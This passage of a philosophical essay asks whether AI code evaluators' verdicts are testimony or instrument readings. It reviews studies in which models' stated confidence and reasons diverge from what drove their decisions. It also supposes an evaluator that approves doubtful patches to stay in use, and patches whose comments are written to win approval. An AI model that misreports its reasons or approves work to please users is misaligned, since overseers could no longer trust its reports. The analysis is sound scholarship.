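Researchers can also test use without looking inside the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked the models to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

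In standard decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well)

Here *p* is the agent's probability that the patient is ill, and *u* is the value it places on taking that action when the patient is ill or well. Yamin and colleagues don't have to know *u*, because whatever the agent values, the patient's true condition can affect its choice only through *p*. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of a hundred patients, but diagnoses illness more often in those who are ill than in those who are well. The model must be using information that the 30% leaves out, so 30% can't be the belief it acted on. The test also allows for some randomness in the choices and for aversion to risk.

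Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used statistical models of fever and crying in children built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, which they ran five times. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the strict test, but by very different amounts. The researchers measured the failure by how much better they could predict a model's decision when they knew the patient's true condition as well as the stated probability. The improvement was 0.2% for GPT-5 at high reasoning on diabetes, 11.5% for the same model on crying, and 22.8% for DeepSeek R1 on fever. Some of the improvement could be due to other details of the case that affected the model's decision, but it was still statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations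 after the researchers controlled for those details.

Neither passing nor failing these tests shows whether a model has beliefs. A doctor has beliefs but would fail if she said 30% and then acted on a hunch. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that reported random probabilities and took random actions would pass their main test. The results do show that the reviewer can't assume that "95% confident" is the estimate behind the evaluator's verdict.

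### Stated reasons and actual drivers

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made a similar comparison for reasons. They asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. One drug might be safer, for example, while the other was more effective. Using 400 training problems per theme, they fitted a formula to each model's choices:

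logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the model chooses the first option, and the logit function converts *p* to log-odds. *d_f* is the first option's lead on attribute *f*, *β_f* is the weight that the model's earlier choices imply for that attribute, and *β₀* is any general tendency to prefer the first option. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

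Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking. The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to drive its choice only 61.0% of the time. Close calls explain part of the gap. The stated and inferred attributes differed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most nearly equally, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest leader. The models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't choosing reasons at random.

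Freedman and Toni tested which attribute had more influence in 314 cases where the stated driver of the choice differed from the inferred one. Removing the inferred driver from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. If the evaluator's stated reason for rejecting the patch is "a flaw in the login code", the reviewer could therefore fix the login code and still get the same verdict.

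Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", a term from a view on which believing something consists in behaving in stable ways, whatever is happening inside the believer. They claim only a weak version of superficial belief for the models, because the models' choices were stable enough to predict but their explanations captured only part of what drove those choices.

### Moore's paradox

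The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the second half denies what the first half conveyed. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models respond to this connection.

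One study tested 200 statements on Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. In a typical prompt, a speaker called Robin sincerely said "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model was asked whether this made sense. Except for Haiku with reasoning switched on, the models ranked the sentence as people do, between an ordinary statement and a contradiction. In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added her own comment. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. So the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence, not only to its wording.

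Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, what situation she might be in when she said the paradoxical sentence. If a model understood the sentence by reasoning about speakers, its two sets of answers should match. When asked what Robin would say, most of the models followed the rule that one should assert only what one believes. If she had evidence that a glass walkway was safe but did not believe it, they expected her to say that it wasn't safe. When asked to interpret the sentence, many of the same models thought that Robin might well say "It's safe, but I don't believe that" in this situation. With reasoning, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which their own earlier answers implied she would not have said it. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning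 traces, which suggests that they were recalling a known rule about the paradox.

The questions were all about Robin, so this experiment tests whether the models know the rule, not whether their own statements are sincere. A con artist also knows that people take assertions as signs of belief, and relies on this to deceive people.

### Whether probes can find beliefs without behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are "too fragile" to answer practical questions such as when to trust a model. One reason is that researchers tend to look for the concepts they already have. Probes of a model trained on the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the board by black and white or by the two players' turns. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might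 have found "widely believed by experts" instead.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer might accept that her client is innocent throughout the trial and doubt it at home. Accepted claims also guide behaviour, can occur across many topics and have to fit with other claims to some extent, so they could do well on all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The difference appears only across contexts, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour in many settings.

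The distinction matters for an evaluator, which might treat a patch as correct when grading it and as doubtful when asked to rewrite the code. Researchers could test for this by describing the same patch as part of a hobby project and as part of a hospital's software. The evaluator could reasonably set a higher bar for merging the patch into the hospital's software, but its estimate of whether the code is correct should not change.

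One of Yamin and colleagues' checks comes fairly close to this. They asked for the same medical probabilities after telling the models that a particular scoring rule would apply. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt, but Llama-4 Scout's changed more than twice as much. All the models shifted further when told to use Bayesian reasoning. A scoring rule is a poor substitute for real stakes, so this is only slight evidence that the steadier models have beliefs rather than acceptances.

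Friedman and Duede's objection is strong against anyone who infers a belief from a successful probe alone. It is weaker against Herrmann and Levinstein, who already require the representation to affect behaviour. Researchers will probably need both probes and behavioural tests, since even random answers can pass a behavioural test.

### From belief to sincerity

The probing results make it fairly plausible that large models have internal states that track the truth of factual sentences and affect their output. If those states are beliefs, a model's statements can match or contradict them, which is a minimum requirement for sincerity. But the results don't show that a model evaluating a particular patch has such a state about that patch.

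A mismatch also doesn't amount to insincerity. People often misreport their reasons in good faith. A manager may say that she hired someone for his experience when his accent was what impressed her, and she is mistaken about herself, not lying. The mismatches found by Freedman and Toni and by Yamin and colleagues fit this description at least as well as they fit deception. To show that the evaluator was insincere, researchers would need evidence that it represented the patch as broken, that this representation guided its other behaviour, and that it returned "correct" anyway for some reason other than a faulty connection between that representation and its verdict. The reviewer would then have a strong reason to stop trusting the evaluator.

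Even a sincere evaluator might not be testifying. Fricker's friend sincerely expressed a belief when he muttered to himself about forgetting his sun cream, but he wasn't telling anyone anything. A probe for truth can't show that the evaluator intends to inform the reviewer. A speaker can also believe what she says without being fully responsible for it. If a four-year-old sincerely says that she shut the gate and the dog gets out, nobody holds her to account as they would an adult. Someone who thinks that testifying means answering for what one says could therefore accept that the evaluator has beliefs and still deny that its verdict is testimony.

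## Whether testifying requires commitment and accountability

If a senior colleague tells the reviewer that her patch is safe and it then breaks the login page, she can ask him why he said so and expect an answer. If he has none, she can blame him and rely on him less in future. Some philosophers think a statement is testimony only when a speaker is accountable for it in this way, whatever the speaker believes or intends.

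### Telling as giving an assurance

Assurance theories compare telling with promising. If a colleague predicts that he will be in the office on Friday, his listeners have some evidence that he will be there. If he promises to be there, he also takes on an obligation to them. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think telling works in a similar way. The speaker takes responsibility for what she says, and this gives the hearer a reason to believe it that he wouldn't get from merely observing her opinion.

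Hinchman's *Assertion and Testimony* starts from the grammatical point that people assert propositions but tell other people things. He argues that a speaker who tells a hearer something presents herself as intending him to be justified in believing it, partly because he recognises that intention. Grice's definition is similar, but his speaker aims to produce a belief rather than provide a reason for one. Hinchman therefore thinks that telling is more like advising than commanding. For example, a reviewer who is told "it's safe" can ask another question without disobeying the speaker.

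Taking responsibility doesn't replace being reliable. Hinchman finds it plausible that a speaker can't justify anyone's belief unless she is in fact reliable, so a colleague who takes full responsibility for a wild guess gives the reviewer very little reason to believe it. The assurance also gives her someone to go back to. If the lead developer asks the reviewer why she merged the patch, she can say her colleague told her it was safe, and he then has to explain himself. Goldberg calls this "epistemic buck-passing".

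Nick Leonard objects that Hinchman's definition requires listeners to recognise what a speaker intends them to believe. This takes a fairly sophisticated grasp of other minds, which small children lack, yet people tell children things all the time. Hinchman replies with another example of a promise, in which a parent tells a child that he can watch a video once he has picked up his Legos. Hinchman says the child can't work out what the parent intends him to think, but he can feel the authority of the promise, and the parent teaches him how promising works by treating him as a party to it. Someone might defend challenging and correcting chatbots in the same way, but a child grows into someone who answers for his own promises, while correcting a chatbot in one conversation usually has no effect on the next.

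Tanesini (2018) holds in *Silencing and Assertion* that a speaker who tells someone something commits herself to being in a good enough position to know it, and to answering proper challenges. She focuses mainly on people who can't make these commitments because of how others treat them. For example, a woman with the relevant expertise may try to assert something, but her colleagues may take it as a mere suggestion, even though they understand what she was trying to do. So whether a speaker succeeds in committing herself depends partly on her listeners.

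On Tanesini's account, a commitment requires certain attitudes from hearers, but it doesn't follow that those attitudes are enough. The silenced speakers she discusses could have defended their claims if anyone had let them. Deciding to treat the evaluator as answerable wouldn't give it that ability, just as drivers couldn't make parking meters able to answer by agreeing to hold them answerable.

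### Brandom's scorekeeping and the parrot

Robert Brandom's theory makes this kind of responsibility part of saying anything meaningful. To assert something, in his view, is to commit to defending it with reasons and to accept that others may judge those reasons. The people in a conversation keep score of what each speaker is committed to and what each is entitled to claim. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) illustrate the social side of this in *The Testimony Gap* with Brandom's example of a chess player. She may consider herself good at chess, but she has that status only if players whose judgement she respects recognise it.

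One commitment brings others with it. Someone who claims that an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Brandom thinks that understanding the word "copper" consists in grasping connections like these, some of which are to action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really understand what he is saying if it doesn't occur to him to grab his favourite toy and run. Similarly, a colleague who calls the patch safe but won't run it on his own computer gives the reviewer reason to doubt that he means it.

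Brandom contrasts human speakers with a parrot trained to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot might detect red things as well as a person does, but it hasn't committed itself to the thing being coloured and not green, and it can't defend its claim. Brandom says that the parrot is working "at most as a measuring instrument". Someone who hears the squawk can still infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, because the parrot reliably squawks at red things. When a person says "that's red", the listener can also use what he said as a premise in her own reasoning.

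Sparrow and Flenady argue that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. But language models handle the connections between words far better than a parrot does. Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and can't be green at the same time, but they reply that it can't stop when a traffic light turns red, or bear responsibility for failing to stop. The first point is weak, because developers can connect a model to other systems. An evaluator that controls merging could return "broken" and then block the patch, and its behaviour would fit its words better than the two-year-old's does. The comparison with the parrot therefore depends on the claim that machines can't bear responsibility.

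### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady's main argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do.
3. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony gives nobody a reason to believe anything, unless a person vouches for it by taking responsibility for its accuracy.
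5. Therefore AI outputs justify belief only where a person vouches for them.

They call the missing responsibility a "testimony gap", by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that appears when a machine causes harm and no human seems to be to blame. They think people overlook the gap because someone has almost always vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. On this view, a nurse who trusts a thermometer is really trusting the people who made it and the hospital that bought it.

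Sparrow and Flenady support the second step by pointing to a near consensus that machines are not moral agents. They explain this by saying that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that people recognise these feelings in faces and bodies. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They acknowledge that this explanation is open to doubt. A completely paralysed woman who types with a switch seems as responsible for her words as anyone else. But the argument doesn't depend on their explanation, and many philosophers have other reasons for denying that machines are moral agents.

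A more serious problem is that "responsibility" may mean different things in the first two steps. Brandom's speaker is responsible for giving reasons, while the consensus about machines concerns moral responsibility. A system might be able to give reasons for a verdict, and withdraw it when someone refutes them, without ever deserving blame. Sparrow and Flenady reply that making a claim is an action like any other. People criticise each other for careless claims, feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, exclude unreliable speakers from later discussions, and punish professionals for serious errors. But some of this also applies to the evaluator. The reviewer can criticise its verdict and stop consulting it, although she can't make it ashamed. The argument therefore works only if a speaker must be open to shame or punishment, and it isn't obvious that keeping score of people's commitments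 requires either.

### Whether unvouched outputs are evidence

Sparrow and Flenady write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" if nobody vouches for them. Yet they accept Brandom's point that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is present, and they allow that a person can observe a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis. It is hard to see how evidentially worthless outputs could support those beliefs.

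Suppose a programmer works alone and keeps a record of an evaluator's verdicts. In the past, 80% of her patches have worked, and the evaluator has approved 95% of the working patches and 10% of the broken ones. If it approves a new patch of the same kind, the probability that the patch works rises from 80% to about 97%:

(0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

Nobody has vouched for the evaluator here, but its approval is plainly evidence.

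Sparrow and Flenady could say that the approval gives the programmer no reason by itself, since she also needs the record. This is true, but thermometer readings also depend on calibration, and reductionists think that what people say needs independent support too. Someone could also reply that the programmer vouches for the evaluator by relying on it. Sparrow and Flenady do hold that she is responsible for her belief. But if privately drawing a conclusion counts as vouching, then a hiker who sees tracks and concludes that a bear has passed has vouched for the tracks, and the requirement no longer rules anything out.

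The fourth step is therefore false as it stands, and the gap concerns testimony, not all evidence. But the programmer still loses something by relying on the evaluator instead of a colleague. When a colleague calls the patch "safe", he commits himself to what follows from its being safe, including that it doesn't expose users' passwords, even if he never mentions passwords. If the programmer's record shows only which patches crashed, the evaluator's "safe" supports only the conclusion that this one probably won't crash. And if someone challenges the claim, she can't pass the challenge on to the evaluator. Sparrow and Flenady make this point with a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell: "the machine said so" may excuse someone for passing on a false claim, but it doesn't justify the claim. To justify it, she would have to give reasons to think the machine is reliable.

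### What a person can vouch for

Sparrow and Flenady don't require the person who vouches for a machine to understand fully how it works. It may be enough that she has observed the machine and found it reliable, and that her peers trust her judgement. But other people must be able to assess the consequences of using it. If a police force uses an AI system's predictions to justify arrests in a community it has long over-policed, a good record of accuracy doesn't settle whether the force should keep using them this way. Sparrow and Flenady compare permission to rely on a machine to a common law ruling, which later judges can revise or revoke. For this reason, they think people can only plaster over the testimony gap.

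They also say that vouching can turn a mere output into a judgement. Whether it does depends on what the person vouches for. Suppose the company's head of testing has studied the evaluator and tells the reviewer that 97% of its approvals are sound. She has testified about the evaluator but has not told the reviewer that this patch is correct, so her statement is still true if the patch belongs to the other 3%. Like the makers of Sam's thermometer, she vouches for the device, and the reviewer is still relying on a reading, along with her word for how reliable such readings are.

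The verdict becomes a person's own claim only if someone adopts it. Anyone who checked each patch well enough to adopt the verdict responsibly would hardly need the evaluator. A company could instead endorse all the verdicts in advance, which would make them candidates for proxy assertion, where one party asserts something through another person or a device. Sparrow and Flenady worry about the opposite case, in which people get the blame for outputs they never endorsed and couldn't have checked.

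The people who wrote the training text may not be responsible for a model's output either. A programmer who once explained in a forum why a certain function is unsafe was answerable for that explanation. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that this history supports a model's output only if the corrections that kept the original claims accurate survive training. It predicts that training will preserve general patterns in people's writing more consistently than who made a claim, where it came from, or what counted against it. If so, the programmer has influenced the evaluator's verdict but doesn't answer for it, and the reviewer cannot find her.

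*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes relying on public grounds instead of someone who vouches for a claim. In high-stakes domains, an AI system would assert or deny something only when it could present a certificate that auditors could check and the public could contest. Otherwise it would return "Undetermined". Neither a stated probability nor a reliable process would be enough. For a software patch, the certificate might be a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. This would give the reviewer excellent grounds, but the same proof from a pocket calculator would be just as good. In Brandom's terms, the certificate would entitle the reviewer to the claim without anyone being committed to it. If the specification turned out to be wrong, the reviewer would still have to find a person to answer for that.

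### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give an account of accountability that doesn't start from moral agency. They argue that something can make assertions only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. Pretrained models without fine-tuning fail this requirement, because their outputs function at most as likely continuations of the text. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" in reliable sources, may meet it. A code evaluator rewarded for matching test results is a good candidate. The case is weaker if it was rewarded only for verdicts that users liked, because the function of its verdicts would more likely be to please users than to describe the code.

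Butlin and Viebahn argue that the fine-tuned models still fail the second requirement, openness to sanction. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that on this account a speaker is open to sanction only if other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and fine-tuning on human ratings arguably makes some models sensitive to people's assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for current models. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

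Butlin and Viebahn defend the condition about interests with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their feedback, but it doesn't seem to assert anything. They think this is because losing credibility isn't bad for it.

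Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, switch from stating to asking or pretending, or understand its display in any robust sense. They think that if engineers added these abilities, it would be less clear that the device wasn't asserting anything. This is a good reply. The example shows that the first two conditions aren't enough for assertion, but it can't show which missing ability matters, because an ordinary thermometer lacks so many.

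Williams and Bayne also observe that losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense, although toddlers do learn from being corrected, as when an adult tells them that the dinosaur is really a rhinoceros. Butlin and Viebahn could accept that toddlers don't fully assert things. But a dying man who tells his daughter where he has hidden the family's money also has nothing to lose if she later finds that he was wrong. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that he is still the kind of being that others can sanction, which seems right, but the threat of a sanction can hardly be her reason for believing him.

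### Whether retraining or withdrawal is a sanction

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, the people the agent answers to. The forum must be able to ask the agent about its actions, discuss the answers with it, and sanction it. Kun thinks too much of today's AI allows none of these. The reviewer can at least question a chatbot-style evaluator and argue with it, although Freedman and Toni's results suggest that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its verdict. It is less clear how she could sanction it.

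Schlangen (2025) argues in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can have no consequences. For people, the consequences range from mild annoyance to loss of status or freedom. One reply is that models face consequences too, since users correct them, developers retrain them, and disappointed customers stop using them. Schlangen allows that retraining and the loss of customers create some semblance of accountability, "but only in aggregate".

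The evaluator most resembles an accountable person in how it responds to correction. If the reviewer points out a bug, the evaluator will often withdraw its approval, as a committed speaker should. But a speaker who gives way under any pressure isn't honouring a commitment, so it matters whether the evaluator responds to good reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scored the stability of nine models' commitments and the quality of their reasons in 6,778 cases. Stability had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the score for local grounds and 0.49 with the score for whether the reasons were sufficient overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two scores put the cases in the same order. The models therefore tended to be steadier where their reasons were better, but many steady answers must have had poor reasons. A reviewer shouldn't treat an evaluator's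 refusal to back down as a sign that it is right. Even when a correction works, its effect normally ends with the conversation unless developers store it or train on it.

Retraining has a lasting effect, but it looks more like repair. Like recalibrating the thermometer, it makes similar errors less likely whether or not the model has any interest in avoiding them. A person who expects to lose her colleagues' trust can also take more care before she speaks, whereas developers usually retrain a model after the error. The company pays for retraining, which may give it a good reason to be careful but doesn't make the evaluator accountable.

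It is also unclear what the reviewer has penalized by withdrawing an evaluator from use. Schlangen notes that people confuse a chatbot as a type with its individual instances, and that developers can restore one from a backup. If the reviewer's company cancels its subscription, copies of the same evaluator go on returning verdicts to other companies, whereas a human reviewer who loses her job has no copies that can keep working.

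On Butlin and Viebahn's account, none of these responses is a sanction unless things can be bad for the model. Someone might answer that sanctions matter only because they make speakers more accurate, so retraining is at least as good. That is a reasonable view of what the reviewer should want. But this view treats accountability as a means to reliability, and people already make instruments reliable without holding them accountable.

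An evaluator with interests might also be less useful to her. If it cared about staying in use, and reviewers tended to complain when it rejected their patches, it would have a motive to approve doubtful ones. The prospect of losing credibility encourages honesty only when other people are likely to discover the errors. Having interests would bring the evaluator closer to testifying, on Butlin and Viebahn's account, but could also give it a reason to mislead her.

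### Responding to norms and owning them

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them, which explains why an evaluator can behave so much like a committed speaker. A system responds to norms if it follows them, adjusts when it breaks them, and repairs misunderstandings. For instance, when a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", its answer supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital, and the model adjusts when users correct it. A speaker owns norms if she treats her claims as commitments for which others can hold her to account. Leighton argues that language models already respond to norms but don't own them.

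According to Williams and Bayne, people expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, avoid contradicting herself a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. They think advanced chatbots do all of this impressively, though far from perfectly. This is good evidence that chatbots respond to the norms of assertion, but weaker evidence that they own their claims, because a system could learn each of these behaviours from examples of people who do own theirs.

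If a colleague approves the patch on Monday and realises on Thursday that he missed a bug, he will normally tell the reviewer without being asked, because he still regards the approval as his. An evaluator that runs only when prompted can't volunteer a correction. Developers could build one that rechecked its old verdicts every night and sent out retractions, and it would do much of what an accountable colleague does. Anyone who still denied that it owned its verdicts would probably have to appeal to its lack of interests or remorse.

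Leighton warns against turning one theory's requirements into conditions for taking part in language at all, and would rather ask whether a requirement is needed for a particular purpose. He is too confident in starting from the claim that most parties agree that language models lack mental states, since Mendozza and Søgaard's results give some reason to doubt that. But his method works well for accountability. If the reviewer wants someone who owes her an explanation when the patch fails, a source that only responds to norms is not enough. If she wants to know whether the patch will fail, she needs to know how often the evaluator is wrong about similar patches, and ownership matters only if it affects that rate. Schlangen suggests that unsupported claims do less harm when a test soon follows, so she has less need of anyone's assurance if she can run the patch on a spare server before merging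 it.

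## Whether a language model can be read as an instrument

Even if the evaluator isn't a speaker, its verdict isn't necessarily an instrument reading. A stopped clock isn't a speaker, but nobody can learn the time from it. If the reviewer stops looking for someone to hold responsible and treats "correct and safe to merge" as a device's output, she has to ask what the device responds to and how often it is wrong.

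### What makes an output a reading

An output supports conclusions about an object in the way a thermometer's display does if it meets four conditions:

1. It varies with a definite quantity or property of the object.
2. It has a fixed scale, so the same output stands for the same value every time.
3. Someone has measured its error over a stated range of cases.
4. The user can tell when a case falls outside that range.

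A clinical thermometer meets these conditions well. The number on its display rises with a child's temperature, and 38.2 stands for the same temperature on Friday as on Monday. The manufacturer has checked it against a more accurate thermometer between, say, 35 and 42 degrees, and it shows an error message outside those limits. Its working range also includes the conditions in which people use it. If a child has just drunk hot tea, the reading can look ordinary but be wrong, so the parent has to know to wait.

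Real instruments meet the conditions only approximately, and getting that close can take a long time. Freiman and Miller summarise Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, in which water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but showed different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath. Nobody had a correct thermometer to compare them with, so scientists used theories about the likely causes of the discrepancy to adjust the thermometers until they agreed as closely as possible, and used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, because no clock ticks at a perfectly stable rate.

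A language model doesn't have to be free of error to count as an instrument. But researchers can't calibrate models against each other quite as scientists did with thermometers. Two models may agree because their developers trained them on much the same text, in which case they will also share mistakes.

### Sosa and Goldberg on learning from instruments

Ernest Sosa thinks that learning from testimony is a kind of learning from instruments. As Freiman explains in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023), Sosa's reason is that people can't look into each other's minds and have to rely on the medium of language to find out what others think. Sosa thinks speakers and gauges are both useful because their outputs regularly indicate the truth, and that it matters little whether anyone asserted the output.

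Sosa distinguishes instruments from the senses. People may trust their eyes by default, but they need some rational basis for trusting a device, and they get it by induction. Each time the device turns out to be right, the user has more support for relying on it, until she takes its reliability for granted. Someone may follow a satellite navigation system every day with almost no idea how it works.

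Freiman objects that Sosa doesn't explain how users find out that an instrument was right. This is easy with a fuel gauge, because a driver will soon notice an empty tank. It is harder with a code evaluator. The reviewer will hear about approved patches that crash, but a security hole might go unnoticed for years. Until it is found, she will count the approval as a success, and her record will make the evaluator look better than it is.

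Freiman and Miller also object that people say many false things, so if testimony gave knowledge only because it was generally reliable, nobody would learn anything from it. Sosa could reply that hearers rely on particular speakers about particular subjects. Their other objection is more useful here. Instruments stay reliable because people keep maintaining and recalibrating them, and users who take that reliability for granted depend on this work. If the evaluator's developers replace the underlying model, the reviewer is using a different instrument under the same name, and her record of the old model's verdicts may no longer apply.

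Sanford Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one formed by relying on an instrument's output or "read-out". On his early view, the user's belief is only as good as her own grounds for relying on the device. Freiman and Miller report that he later allowed some support even for a user with no track record to go on, because manufacturers follow norms when they design and test a device, and users may legitimately expect them to have done so. Goldberg still holds that the processes inside an instrument are merely causal, while a speaker's thinking can itself help to justify what the hearer believes. Freiman and Miller reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that only something with a psychology can testify.

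Goldberg's later view fits ordinary practice better. Sam has probably never tested his thermometer. He thinks it is accurate to a tenth of a degree because the manufacturer printed that on the box, so his instrument-based belief about his daughter's temperature depends on a testimony-based belief about the thermometer. He could check it against another thermometer instead of taking the manufacturer's word, but few parents do. Similarly, a reviewer who relies on the developers' published accuracy figure takes their word about the evaluator instead of a colleague's word about the patch.

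How far the makers' word can be trusted depends on what they tested and what they want. Freiman and Miller mention that car manufacturers design speedometers to show more than the car's true speed, for safety and liability reasons. A driver who knows this can correct for it. A company that sells evaluators to programmers might be tempted to make them too lenient, since customers may not like having their patches rejected, and a reviewer who hasn't been told about that bias can't correct for it.

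### A model that returns pass or fail

Suppose an evaluator is used only to check whether a patch makes a Python function meet its written specification, and it returns only "pass" or "fail". If its developers have run it on thousands of such patches that people had already checked by other means, it can come close to being an instrument.

The developers would first have to show that the evaluator's output varies with whether the patch works. On Alan Millar's account, as Freiman describes it, a driver can learn from a fuel gauge how much fuel she has because the fuel causes the needle's position and she can recognise what that position indicates. A "pass" might instead be caused by something that usually accompanies working code, such as tidy comments. The developers could test for this by breaking the code in tidy patches, leaving the comments alone, and checking whether the evaluator still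 passes them.

The developers can easily set the scale by stipulating that "pass" stands for meeting the specification, so the output doesn't need to mean anything by itself. Leighton distinguishes the way a fuel gauge physically tracks the fuel level from the way language represents things through symbols that agents use. Whether models' outputs represent the world as language does is disputed, but an instrument reading requires only physical tracking. Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that language models' outputs are meaningless can therefore still use this model as a gauge.

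The error takes more work to establish than a single accuracy figure suggests. Take the evaluator described earlier, which approves 95% of working patches and 10% of broken ones. When 80% of patches work, its approval raises the probability that a patch works to about 97%. If the reviewer moves to a project where only 20% of patches work, the same approval gives a much lower figure:

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8) ≈ 0.70

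The evaluator hasn't changed, but nearly a third of its approvals are now wrong. The reviewer needs to know both error rates and roughly how many of the patches she is reviewing are broken. She also needs a test large enough to estimate the error rates. An evaluator that wrongly passes 1% of broken patches has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300 broken patches in a test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 doesn't establish that this error rate is below 1%.

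Such an evaluator is most likely to fail the last condition, that the user can tell when a case is out of range. A thermometer displays an error message in that case, but a model that has been reliable only on Python may return the same "pass" for a patch in another language. The developers can add a separate program that rejects files in other languages. It is much harder to write one that recognises an unusual kind of bug, or a patch with comments meant to win approval.

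### A model that answers in prose

Suppose the reviewer instead asks a general chatbot whether her company should switch to a new encryption library, and the chatbot writes four paragraphs about the library's design and the risks of using it. The paragraphs don't vary with any one property of the library. They also have no fixed scale, since "reasonably mature" could describe a well-tested library in one answer and a neglected one in the next.

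Researchers could split the paragraphs into separate claims, check each one and count the errors. The resulting error rate for answers about encryption libraries would help the reviewer. But a chatbot that answers questions about anything has no stated range. Her next question may be about employment law, where nobody has measured the error rate, and the answer will be just as fluent.

It is also unclear what a language model would be measuring. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and reference standards that would expose a mistake, and a model working from text alone, which produces the sentence because such numbers are typical of such reports. If someone added lead to the sample, the laboratory's figure would go up but the model's would stay the same, so the model isn't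 measuring the lead, even if its figure happens to be right.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* retells Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story about an octopus, which makes a more general version of this point. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and starts impersonating one of the people, though it has never seen either island. It might do this well for a long time, but if a storm flattened one island overnight, it wouldn't know until somebody sent a message about it.

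This suggests that a model trained on text measures the text. Ruyant, whom *Grounding Without Corrective Control* also cites, concludes that these systems represent what it would be appropriate to write, not the world. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an Alignment Forum post from the time of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, argues more specifically that a model answering immediately usually draws on what people wrote in relevant documents, particularly documents resembling the sources that led to true answers during fine-tuning. An immediate answer would then be something like a survey of what trusted sources have written. When a model first writes out its reasoning, that reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, so the comparison probably fits current reasoning models less well.

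A language model that measures text can also measure the world. A barometer responds to air pressure, and people use it to predict storms because they know how pressure and storms are connected. What people write is also connected to the world. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, people would have written different books, and models would now name Lyon as the capital. So we can't rule out reading a model as an instrument just because it responds to text. But users rarely know how closely the text follows the facts on their topic, and the connection fails for common misconceptions, recent events and anything nobody wrote down.

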